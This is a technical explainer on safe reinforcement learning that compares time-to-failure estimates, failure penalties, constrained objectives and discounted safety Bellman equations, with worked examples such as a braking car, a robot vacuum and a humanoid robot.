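In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (ICLR 2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues give a learning agent an estimate of its time to failure as an extra input. They wanted to address the fact that an agent penalized for frequent failures early in training can become too cautious to learn its task. In a small grid world, an agent that had to cross an island without entering the water ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near its start. When the researchers also gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

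In most environments no one can supply that distance, so their method trains a second neural network to estimate something similar. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps before the agent reached an unsafe state. If the agent never reached one, the label is the full horizon, 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. The network learns from these labels to assign a probability to each range of four steps. The agent receives these probabilities with its usual observations, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

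The researchers tested the method in simulation on a robot hand turning a pen, a car in traffic, and two navigation tasks with hazards. The table shows the results for CPO, an established algorithm designed to keep the average total penalty for violations below a limit.

| Task | Performance, without → with the estimate | Violations in training, without → with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | return 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 drops |
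| Driving in traffic | success rate 9% → 47% | total cost 2,715 → 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal | return 6.25 → 11.63 | cost per 100 steps 1.61 → 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons | return 0.91 → 2.21 | cost per 100 steps 1.64 → 1.53 |

Three other algorithms also improved on all four tasks, though one raised its driving success rate only from 8% to 15%. Each result is an average of five training runs, and the runs varied widely. The 47% success rate, for example, had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

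The estimate helped more when the agent learned from camera images. On the goal task, CPO's return rose from 2.54 to 8.13, and its cost rate fell from 2.0 to 1.7. This is a 15% fall. The paper lists it as 30%, which fits only if we count just the part of the rate above 1.

Mani and colleagues found that the spread of possible times to failure mattered. Giving the agent only its current policy's expected chance of failure did not help, because CPO already estimates that. A distribution based only on the current policy helped, but one based on several recent policies helped more. They also tried different horizons on the driving task and found little benefit beyond about 50 steps.

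This estimate differs from the safety value because it reflects what recent policies did, not what the best policy could do. If those policies never learned to brake, a car 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s will seem to be 2.5 seconds from failure, although it can easily stop. The opposite error, rating a state as safe when failure is unavoidable, is more dangerous. The researchers give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. Failure is already certain at the entrance, but it is so many steps away that the network rates the entrance as safe.

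### What each measure is for

Some of these measures work better than others when the dynamics are random or when the margin has no natural unit, for example because it combines metres and degrees.

| Measure | Question | If the world is random | If the margin has no natural unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | How close will the agent come to failure if it does its best? | The worst case ignores how likely each outcome is | The sign keeps its meaning, but the size does not |
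| Time to failure | How long until failure, given some assumed behaviour? | An average can hide a small chance of early failure | No loss, because only the sign of the margin matters |
| Failure probability | How likely is failure before the horizon ends? | No loss, if the probabilities are right | No loss |
| Share of safe actions | How much choice does the agent have now? | "Safe" needs a probability cut-off | No loss, but the share depends on how we measure actions |
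| Smallest disturbance | How much can go wrong before the agent fails? | It ignores how likely each disturbance is | No loss, but different disturbances need a common scale |
| Robustness score | How far is this trajectory from breaking the rule? | The score varies from run to run | The sign keeps its meaning, but the size does not |

Designers can also combine measures. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train their networks to estimate the distribution of outcomes, then average only the worst part, such as the worst 10%. This takes some account of how likely the outcomes are, without letting the many good ones offset the few that end in failure.

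## Why the smallest margin is not a sum of rewards

The safety value is a minimum over time, while the return in ordinary reinforcement learning is a sum. The argument that safety therefore needs an objective of its own has three steps:

1. Wide margins at other times do not make up for a failure.
2. In a sum of rewards, they can.
3. An agent that maximises a sum may therefore fail even if it has learned its objective perfectly.

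Suppose an agent steers one of the two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, and its reward each minute is the margin in miles. One route gives margins of 5, 5, −1, 5 and 5, and another gives 1 every minute for five minutes. The first route has the higher sum, 19 against 5, but the lower smallest margin, −1 against 1. A policy that maximises the sum takes the first route and brings the aircraft to four miles apart. Discounting doesn't change the choice, since with γ = 0.9 the sums are 15.6 and 4.1. More training doesn't help, because the policy already maximises its reward.

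The first step is true by definition, since the failure set contains only states that the system must never enter. If the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner would accept a scuffed table leg in exchange for a clean floor, scuffing belongs in the reward and not in the failure set. The second step is easier to dispute, because the reward doesn't have to be the margin. A penalty of more than 14 points for coming too close would be enough to make the second route better.

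### Penalising failure enough

Designers commonly subtract a penalty when the agent fails and pick its size by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty exists under these assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, the rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and an optimal policy exists.
- The agent pays the penalty p once, on entering the failure set, and the episode then ends.
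- From every state in the unavoidable-failure region, failure follows within T steps at most, whatever the agent does.

There is then a finite threshold, p*. For any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the safe set, and it earns as much reward as any policy that never fails could earn. In discrete time the threshold is:

p* = [ R_U × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − J_min ] / γ^T

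R_U is the highest reward available in the unavoidable-failure region. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the safe set, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a state inside it. J_min is the lowest value of any safe state for an agent restricted to policies that never fail.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and J_min is 0. An action that leaves the safe set earns at most 1. If failure can then take 10 steps, the agent collects at most 6.86 from the next step onwards, and the penalty, discounted over 10 steps, counts for 0.349p. Leaving is worse than staying if

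1 + 0.9 × (6.86 − 0.349p) < 0

so p must be above about 23. If failure can take 50 steps, the agent can collect at most 9.95, which is not much more. But only half a per cent of the penalty still counts, and the threshold rises to about 2,150.

This is why short-sighted agents need huge penalties. The reward they can collect on the way to failure never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), while the weight on the penalty, γ^T, shrinks exponentially with the time to failure. For the braking car at 30 m/s, a crash can become unavoidable almost six seconds before it happens. At ten decisions a second that is 60 steps, and the threshold is about 6,200 with γ = 0.9 but only 86 with γ = 0.99.

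Looking further ahead doesn't always lower the threshold, though. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses one point per second until it reaches the far end, which can take five seconds. If it drives off the near end instead, it gains a point during its one-second fall and then breaks. If rewards lose 63% of their weight over a time τ, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 59 for τ = 0.2 seconds, 4.4 for one second and 5.4 for ten seconds. The threshold is higher at ten seconds than at one because the robot gives more weight to the points it will lose while crossing the shelf.

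The threshold also depends on how the designer defines the task's reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target height, any positive penalty was enough. Rewarding it for being near that height at any speed required a penalty of 111, because a satellite can collect this reward as it passes the target height on its way to a crash. A third reward, which decreased with speed and thrust, required a penalty of 136.

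The theorem shows that a reward-maximising agent need not fail if the penalty is large enough, which answers the simplest version of the argument. It is less helpful for choosing the penalty. The formula gives a value that is always sufficient, though a smaller one may be too. Computing it requires T and J_min, and a designer who knew those would already know a lot about the safe set. Setting p extremely high avoids the calculation and does no harm in theory, but in practice it can make the agent explore poorly and the numerical problem harder to solve. The proof also relies on exact values. In a neural network, changing the values outside the safe set can also change those inside, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

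The experimental evidence is mixed. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalties worked better than CPO, the constrained algorithm that Mani and colleagues later used. In *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, however, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the best and worst moments of a trajectory instead of sums over the whole trajectory. With little or no tuning, these agents were safer and reached their goals more often than agents trained with a penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusted during training.

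### A sum that marks the safe set exactly

A designer who only wants to find the safe set can set every task reward to zero. Each term in the threshold formula is then zero, so any positive penalty works. The value of a state is zero if the agent can avoid failure from there and negative if it can't.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for continuous time. In its "travel-cost" formulation, the agent receives zero outside a chosen set and a negative reward for every moment inside it. When that set is the failure set, the first aircraft route might score 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, for a total of −1, while the second totals 0. No reward is positive, so nothing can make up for a failure. Discounting shrinks the negative terms but never changes their sign, so the boundary is exact for any discount factor. Solanki and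 colleagues prove this for an agent that tries to reach the set, and note that the proof for an agent that tries to avoid it is analogous.

The drawback is that all safe states have a value of zero, whether a car is parked 20 metres from a wall or can only just stop in time. This makes the boundary hard to find numerically. When Solanki and colleagues computed the travel-cost values for a simple moving point, they could not identify the boundary from the result, so they drew it in using a separate calculation based on the minimum.

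Small errors also matter more with a sum of penalties. A neural network trained on a discounted version of the same problem had values that were off by 0.02 on average and 0.10 at worst. If the true value is zero throughout the safe set, any error below zero makes a safe state look unsafe, even far from the boundary. With the safety value, an error of 0.10 could misclassify only states whose true value is within 0.10 of zero. A sum of penalties also makes it hard to recognize states from which failure is certain but distant. With γ = 0.9, a single penalty of 1 that is 50 steps away gives a value of −0.005, which is very hard to distinguish from zero.

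*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with a different sum. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with larger rewards further from failure. If it fails at step t of the episode, the penalty is 1/(γ^t (1 − γ)). Discounted back to the start, this is 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the rewards before it could add up to. Safe states therefore have positive values, and states from which failure is unavoidable have negative ones. But the penalty grows quickly with t. With γ = 0.9 it is 29 at step 10, about 1,900 at step 50 and about 380,000 at step 100, so the method needs a limit on episode length. The values inside the safe set now differ from one another, but they reflect the total distance from failure over time, not the closest approach.

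### Why a sum cannot rank policies by their closest approach

No reward that depends only on the present state and action can rank every set of policies by their smallest margin. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms, and in each room it can pass an obstacle at a distance of one metre or three metres. Both routes through a room take equally long and end at the same door. The smallest margin is three metres if the robot takes the wider route in both rooms, and one metre otherwise.

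Let a be the extra return the agent gets for keeping its distance in the first room, and b the extra return for doing so in the second. Keeping its distance only in the first room leaves the smallest margin at 1, the same as never doing so, so a must be 0. Likewise, b must be 0. Keeping its distance in both rooms therefore adds a + b = 0 to the return, although it raises the smallest margin from 1 to 3. This holds for any discount factor.

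A sum can therefore reproduce the sign of the safety value but not its size. This is why two papers by largely the same researchers at Delft University of Technology don't contradict each other. Solanki and colleagues obtain the boundary from a sum, while *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* calls reachability objectives "fundamentally non-additive" and keeps the minimum.

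There is one way around this, which is to give the agent a memory. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, add the smallest margin so far, h, to the state. The first reward is the first margin, and every later one is:

r = min(0, g(x) − h)

The agent loses points only when its margin falls below its previous minimum. It then receives 5, 0, −6, 0, 0 on the first aircraft route, which adds up to −1, and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 on the second, which adds up to 1. These sums equal the smallest margins on the two routes, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise them.

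When outcomes are random and the aim is the highest expected minimum, the agent needs this memory to choose well. Nägele and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. In a variant of it, the agent's second step is a choice between a guaranteed margin of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with a probability of 90% and −2 otherwise. If its smallest margin so far is 1, the gamble is better, with an expected minimum of 0.7 against 0. If its smallest margin so far is −1, the gamble is worse, at −1.1 against −1. Without randomness, an agent that only has to avoid failure can forget the past, because raising the smallest future margin can never lower the smallest margin overall. The safety value can therefore depend on the present state alone. Some other tasks still require memory. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts between two targets and has to visit both. Without memory,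 it must make the same choice every time it is back in the middle, so it reaches only one of them.

Whether an objective uses the worst moment or a sum also affects results in practice. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while limiting its speed. They penalized some agents for their highest speed during the flight and others for the square of their speed at every step. At various penalty sizes, the first group consistently achieved a better trade-off between landing well and keeping the top speed down.

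### What rewards can and cannot express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, one that depends only on the present state and action. Two of its results are relevant to safety.

The first concerns agents with several kinds of reward. A single Markov reward can express a trade-off among them only if the trade-off is a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out "maximise whichever return is lowest" and "maximise one return as long as the other stays above a threshold". The result doesn't apply directly to the smallest margin, because it concerns trade-offs between whole returns, each of which is already a sum over time. The two-room example covers the case of a single trajectory.

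The second result concerns what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. Staying in the safe set is a modal task, because a state is safe if some policy could avoid failure from there. They prove that for any known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies correctly, but that no single reward does so in every environment. To write a reward for staying in the safe set, a designer would first have to work out which states are safe, which is what the agent was supposed to learn. Penalising failure itself avoids this problem, because the penalty depends only on what happens, and the agent learns which states lead to failure.

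Skalse and Abate use a demanding definition of a task in these results. A task is a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses it only if it gives the same ranking. They also show that if the reward only has to make one desired policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Their results are therefore compatible with the theorem about penalties, which describes only optimal policies.

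They prefer the demanding definition because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. A sufficient penalty doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier case with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 23 was enough. But a policy that earns 1 point per step for 30 steps and then fails has a return of 8.6, because discounting reduces the penalty to less than one point by then. A policy that never fails but earns only half a point per step has a return of 5. The optimal policy would collect the rewards and then stay safe, but an agent that hasn't found it yet will prefer the policy that fails.

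### Limits on average cost, and risk that no policy can avoid

Another common approach separates failure from reward but still sums each one. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a reward and a separate cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards among those whose expected sum of costs stays within a limit. If failure is the only cost and the limit is zero, this is the problem Massiani and colleagues solve with a penalty. If the limit is above zero, some failures are acceptable, and a penalty may no longer lead to the right policy.

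They show this with a state in which the agent can either stay put and earn nothing, or earn one point and fail. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on the expected discounted cost is 0.01. Treated as a single choice, failing has a discounted cost of 0.1, so the best permitted policy fails with a probability of 10%. If a penalty for failing replaces the limit, the agent does best to fail every time when the penalty is below 10, and never to fail when it is above 10. Never failing gives up reward that the limit would have let the agent earn. At exactly 10, the discounted penalty cancels the point, so every policy has the same return, however often it fails. The best permitted policy is then among the optimal ones, but the objective gives the agent no reason to choose it over the others.

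When the dynamics are so random that every policy carries some risk, the worst-case safety value is negative everywhere and the safe set is empty. Massiani and colleagues say that their definition of safety no longer suits such a system, and they expect penalties to harm performance there. The natural goal is then a low probability of failure, which can be written as an expected sum of rewards. If the only reward is −1 for failing, failure ends the episode, and there is no discounting, the agent's expected return is minus the probability that it ever fails.

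Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that designers should look for a better reward in these cases, not a new objective. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible, and they consider only policies that eventually end the episode, so the agent can't just stand still. Their penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

or −R_min if that is larger. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest expected time until an episode ends, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. More randomness usually lowers C and so raises the penalty.

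In one example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent loses one point per step and can head for a goal two steps away or a trap one step away. Without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, so the penalty is 2, which is exactly what it takes to make the longer route worthwhile. If the first move instead goes the wrong way 25% of the time, and the last step to the goal fails just as often and has to be repeated, no policy can bring the risk below 25%. C falls to 0.5 and the formula gives a penalty of 4. Working out the two options shows that any penalty above 2.33 is enough here, so the formula overestimates the penalty needed, although they present their threshold as exact.

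Since an agent usually can't know D and C, it can track the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and use the difference as the penalty. In a test on a small grid with lava, where a quarter of all moves were random, fixed penalties that were too small led the agent into the lava more often, and large ones slowed its learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

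### One behaviour or a set of permitted actions

An agent trained on a task reward with a penalty learns one way to do one task. If the designer changes the destination, the rewards change, and the best actions and the penalty needed may change too. An agent that learns the safety value can instead work out which actions in each state lead to another state in the safe set. These permitted actions are the same for every task, and the agent can choose whichever of them suits the current one. Massiani and colleagues show that earning as much reward as possible without ever failing is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent may choose only permitted actions.

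The designer can also recover the safe set from values learned with a sufficient penalty, but this is harder because it requires a cut-off that depends on the task. For the satellite task in which speed and thrust reduced the reward, the cut-off had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A cut-off of zero would have given a smaller set, and the satellite might have been unable to stay inside it.

The table compares four objectives on the two aircraft routes.

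| What the agent maximises | 5, 5, −1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of margins | 19 | 5 | One behaviour, which may include failure |
| Sum of margins, minus 20 for failing | −1 | 5 | One behaviour, which avoids failure if the penalty is large enough |
| Sum of the negative margins only | −1 | 0 | The safe set, with the same value for every safe state |
| Smallest margin | −1 | 1 | The safe set, and how much room the agent has in each state |

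The third objective is a sum, yet it doesn't depend on any task. Sue and colleagues also sum a reward that doesn't depend on a task, and they use the resulting values to check the actions of any task policy. The values are therefore reusable because the objective leaves out the task. Using the minimum also measures how close the agent comes to failure.

The safety value makes a poor goal because it leaves out the task. A car one kilometre from the wall at 20 m/s has a safety value of 960 metres. It can keep that value only by braking fully at once, so an agent that maximises the smallest margin will stop 960 metres from the wall, even if its passenger wants to get out beside the wall. A robot vacuum cleaner trained this way would stay as far from the stairs as it could and never clean the landing. If the agent only has to keep the safety value at or above zero, the car can hold its speed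 for another 48 seconds before it has to brake.

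## Learning the boundary from experience

An agent can learn the safety value because the value of each state depends only on its own margin and on the values of the states that can follow it. The smallest margin on a trajectory is either the present one or the smallest of those still to come, whichever is lower. Nothing the agent does now can change the present margin, so its best choice is the action that leads to the next state with the highest value. This gives the safety Bellman equation:

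V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The braking car, 30 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, has a margin of 30 and a safety value of 20. If it holds its speed for a second, its value drops to 10. If it brakes fully for that second, it will be 22.5 metres from the wall at 5 m/s, and its value will still be 20. The best next value is therefore 20, and the smaller of that and the margin is also 20, so the equation holds.

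### Why the exact equation is not enough

With rewards, an algorithm can start from any guess and apply the Bellman equation until the values settle. The safety Bellman equation doesn't allow this. Take a single state that always leads back to itself, such as a robot vacuum cleaner switched off five metres from the stairs. Its margin is 5 forever, so its safety value is 5. But the equation for this state is

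V = min{ 5, V }

and every number up to 5 solves it. If the first guess is −100, the right-hand side gives −100 again, and the algorithm will go on treating a harmless robot as certain to fall. The corresponding equation for the dust-collecting robot, J = 1 + 0.9J, has only one solution.

The grid method avoids this problem by starting from the margin, which is never below the safety value, and working downwards. A neural network has no such guarantee, because it starts with arbitrary values and its estimates move up and down as it trains. If the estimates for a loop of states all fall too low, each one can be consistent with the next, and they will all stay too low.

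The exact equation is not a contraction, meaning that applying it is not guaranteed to shrink the error. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a discount factor.

### Discounting the minimum

Fisac and colleagues changed the equation to:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Suppose the episode continues after the present step with probability γ. If it ends now, only the present margin counts. If it continues, the exact equation applies. The new equation is the average of these two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

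For the robot that is switched off, V = 5 is now the only solution. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of −100, successive passes give −89.5, −80.05 and so on, and each pass removes a tenth of the remaining error. The proof that this works for any system is short:

1. Take two guesses, V and W, that differ by at most ε in any state.
2. In each state, the best next value under V differs from the best next value under W by at most ε.
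3. Taking the minimum of each with the same margin g(x) can't increase the difference.
4. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γε, and the term (1 − γ)g(x) is the same for both guesses, so it cancels.

Each pass therefore shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value, so all guesses approach the same solution. Jiang and colleagues state the same result for values of state-action pairs, the form most learning algorithms use.

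The interpretation of γ as a chance of continuing applies to one step at a time. The equation compares the present margin with an average over possible futures, so its solution can be higher than the expected smallest margin of an episode of random length. For example, if the margins are 0, 10, and then −10 forever, and γ is 0.5, the equation gives the first state a value of 0. But the expected smallest margin is −2.5, because the episode has a one-in-four chance of lasting long enough to reach −10.

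Random dynamics make averaging more of a problem. If an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability of 99% and to a state worth −1 otherwise, the average next value is 9.89, and the risk of failure has disappeared from view. Ganai and colleagues consider such an average of little use when failure must never happen. They describe an alternative that replaces the margin with a yes-or-no indicator of failure:

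p(x) = 1 if x has failed, and otherwise min over u of the average p(x′)

This recursion gives the probability of failure, discussed earlier, instead of a distance.

### One update, step by step

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns a value Q(x, u) for each action in each state. Here, Q(x, u) is the discounted safety value if the agent takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is 0.8 metres from the stairs and rolling towards them, its present estimate for "carry on" is 0.7, and γ is 0.99. One update works as follows:

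1. The robot records its margin, g(x) = 0.8, carries on, and observes the next state, x′.
2. It looks up its estimates for all the actions available in x′ and takes the highest, say 0.5.
3. It takes the smaller of this number and the present margin, min{0.8, 0.5} = 0.5.
4. It computes a target, y = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.503.
5. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.503 − 0.7) = 0.680.

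If the robot has gone over the edge and the episode ends there, the target is the margin. The robot never needs the function f, because it observes x′ instead of predicting it. When the estimates are accurate enough, the safest action in each state is the one with the highest Q, and the boundary is where the highest Q is zero.

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same steps with the target r + γ max Q(x′, u′), so an existing Q-learning program needs very little change. If a neural network replaces the table, the fifth step adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the target, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

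### What discounting costs

The discounted equation averages the present margin with the result the exact equation would give, which is never higher than that margin. The discounted value is therefore never below the true safety value. Discounting can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable (a false-safe error), but it never makes a safe state look unsafe.

Suppose an agent is on a one-way track. Its margin is 10 at every step until it reaches an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1. The true safety value is −1 all along the track. One step before the failure, the discounted value is 10(1 − γ) − γ, or 10 − 11γ. Two steps before, it is 10(1 − γ) + γ(10 − 11γ), or 10 − 11γ². Continuing in this way gives, for n steps before the failure:

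V = 10 − 11γⁿ

This value is positive when γⁿ is below 10/11. With γ = 0.99, the failure must be at least 10 steps away, and with γ = 0.999, at least 96. With γ = 0.9, even the last state before the failure has a value of 0.1 and counts as safe. At ten decisions a second, ten steps take one second, but the braking car at 30 m/s can be unable to stop in time almost six seconds before it hits the wall.

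A higher γ gives earlier warning but slows learning. The error halves in at most 69 passes with γ = 0.99 and at most 693 with γ = 0.999. Designers usually start with a low γ and raise it during training, since the discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

The scale of the margin matters too, because the large positive margins on the track outweigh the small negative one at its end. If the designer caps the margin at 1, the value becomes 1 − 2γⁿ, and with γ = 0.99 the agent recognises an unavoidable failure up to 68 steps away instead of nine. If the cap is 0, the value is −γⁿ, which is negative at any distance, but all safe states then have a value of zero, so the agent can't tell how far they are from failure.

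### The first experiments and their reception

Fisac and colleagues first checked the new equation by comparing the results of Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions for systems where those exist. They then learned safe sets and policies for larger simulated systems, with up to 18 state variables, using both value learning and policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly.

The systems included a lunar lander and a jumping "half-cheetah", a simulated running robot with 18 state variables. According to Ganai and colleagues, these experiments used the safety value as the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates how good the policy's actions are. Eighteen variables are far too many for a grid, so the half-cheetah's safe set couldn't be checked against an exact solution. The comparison with exact solutions supports the equation, but it can't show how accurately a neural network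 finds the boundary in a large system. Ganai and colleagues list a later method for safe reinforcement learning with 112 state variables, based on lidar readings.

Rohin Shah reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and liked its simplicity, writing that it "should be a one-line change for many deep RL algorithms". Shah saw it as progress because researchers had previously had to choose between training agents without constraints on large problems and training them with constraints on small ones. The work didn't include a reward for performing a task, but Shah suggested that its safe policy could guide an agent's exploration while the agent learned a task. Shah also noted that the approach assumes someone has specified the constraint.

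Shah was right that the change is simple, but one line may not be enough for a large system, because each update to a state's value uses only one step of experience.

### Looking many steps ahead

Suppose someone pushes a humanoid robot and it falls 60 steps later. The first update can lower the value of the last state before the fall. Each earlier state, back to the push, can change only after the state that follows it has changed. Learning from whole episodes avoids this delay, because every state before the fall can immediately get the smallest margin that followed it. However, the agent must wait for the episode to end, and results can vary a lot between episodes.

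Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, combine the two approaches. For each recorded state, their algorithm draws a random number of steps, n, with probability

P(n = k) = (1 − λ) λᵏ⁻¹

The average n is 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 for λ = 0.5, 20 for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. The algorithm takes the smallest margin seen over those n steps. With probability δⁿ it also includes the network's present estimate for the state reached after them, and otherwise it ignores that estimate. The minimum of these numbers is the training target. (Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their paper has a maximum here.)

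The method converges because it occasionally omits the network's own estimate. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the average of δⁿ. This factor is about 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the one-step equation with γ = 0.99. Raising λ towards 1 also brings the solution closer to the true safety value without giving up convergence. In the one-step equation, γ controls both accuracy and convergence.

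The one-step equation is a special case of the new one. If λ is 0, n is always 1, and the average target is (1 − δ)g(x) + δ min{g(x), V(x′)}, which is the discounted equation with γ = δ. On the one-way track with a margin of 10, working out the solution for λ = δ = 0.99 gives

V = 10 − 11 × 0.99ⁿ × (1 + 0.01n)

for a state n steps before the failure. This turns positive at 50 steps, compared with ten steps for the one-step equation. The distortion is much smaller, but it hasn't gone away.

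Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They first trained a walking policy, then held it fixed and learned its safety value in simulation. A random event at the start of each episode pushed the robot towards danger. In two tasks the robot had to stay balanced, first on flat ground and then on slopes and stairs. In the third, it also had to avoid moving obstacles. They then recorded a real G1 while they pushed it or threw balls at it, and applied the learned values to the recordings.

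The table shows the rate of false-safe errors, meaning the share of states followed by a failure that the network classed as safe.

| Method | Simulation: flat ground | Simulation: rough ground | Simulation: obstacles | Real robot: pushes | Real robot: balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| One-step discounted equation | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |
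| Training on whole episodes | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |

The new method also warned earlier. In simulation on flat ground, it flagged danger for nearly all the time between the start of an episode and the failure, compared with 22% for the one-step method.

Part of this gap may come from the settings. The baseline's γ rose from 0.9 to only 0.99, and each network trained for only 2,000 steps. With more training and a γ closer to 1, the one-step method might have done better. The results for intermediate values of λ still suggest that looking further ahead helps, since the false-safe rate in simulation fell steadily as λ rose. The false-safe rate also depended on δ. On flat ground, it rose from 0.2% to 17.5% when δ was reduced from 0.99 to 0.5. The equation predicts this increase, because the network more often ignores what might happen after the n steps when δ is lower.

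On the real robot, long horizons were less useful when the danger was a push. Chen and colleagues suggest that the robot's noisy sensors made its future harder to predict than in simulation, so a network trained to predict far ahead was less reliable. The longest horizon did best when the danger was a ball, which flew along a smooth path and was tracked by motion capture. Even so, the network classed nearly a third of the states that led to failure as safe, far too many for a safety guarantee.

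The learned value describes one walking policy. A negative value means that this policy will fail, although a better one might recover. The test labels are also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would stay safe. They suggest using their targets in algorithms that also improve the policy, but they haven't yet done so.

### Keeping the sign exact

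*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* addresses the distortion itself. Its value function, which it takes from earlier work by Choi and colleagues, multiplies each future margin by a discount before taking the minimum. For an agent that has to avoid failure, the corresponding equation in discrete time is:

W(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u of W(f(x, u)) }

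Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so a future failure always contributes a negative number. The paper proves that the equation is a contraction with a single solution, and that this solution equals the discounted value function from control theory. In its numerical experiments, the learned boundary closely matched conventional solutions. The paper works through the problem of reaching a target and notes that the same arguments apply to avoiding failure.

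The table compares the two equations on the one-way track, where the margin is 10 until failure, when it drops to −1. The last row is for an endless track with no failure.

| Steps before failure | True value | Fisac and colleagues, γ = 0.99 | Fisac and colleagues, γ = 0.999 | Sign-preserving equation, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.89 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.05 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
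| 50 | −1 | 3.34 | −0.46 | −0.61 |
| 100 | −1 | 5.97 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| 500 | −1 | 9.93 | 3.33 | −0.007 |
| No failure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The new equation gives the value the correct sign in every row but doesn't preserve its size. Over an infinite horizon, discounting shrinks any positive margin toward zero, so the smallest discounted margin of a safe trajectory is zero. With a finite horizon, safe states keep positive values, but these shrink as the horizon grows.

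The travel-cost method of Solanki and colleagues has the same weakness, because a neural network would have to distinguish −0.007 from 0 to recognise a failure 500 steps away. The equation of Fisac and colleagues gives clearly different values to a comfortable state and one close to failure, but it gives distant failures the wrong sign even when the network is perfect.

A designer who mainly needs a warning about the next few seconds may therefore prefer the older equation with a high γ. The newer equation suits a designer who needs a correct boundary and can compute the values very accurately.

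### Fitting the differential equation instead

Engineers who know the equations of motion can train a neural network without any experience. In continuous time and without disturbances, the safety value over a horizon that ends at time T satisfies:

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) }, with V(x, T) = g(x)

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the gradient ∇V describes how V changes with each state variable. The first term keeps the value from exceeding the margin. The second is the rate at which the value changes under the best action. Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero.

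For the braking car with a long horizon, V = d − v²/10 no longer depends on time. When the car brakes at b m/s², d falls at v m/s, so V changes at a rate of −v + vb/5. Full braking, b = 5, is the best choice and makes this rate zero. The other term, v²/10, is never negative, so the formula satisfies the equation.

DeepReach, a method of this kind, chooses many points in the state space, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the discrepancy. It needs no discount factor, because the known values at the end of the horizon determine the solution. It also doesn't require the agent to fail, since it can evaluate a point beyond the wall as easily as one in front of it. Feng and colleagues used this approach for the 40-variable system mentioned earlier.

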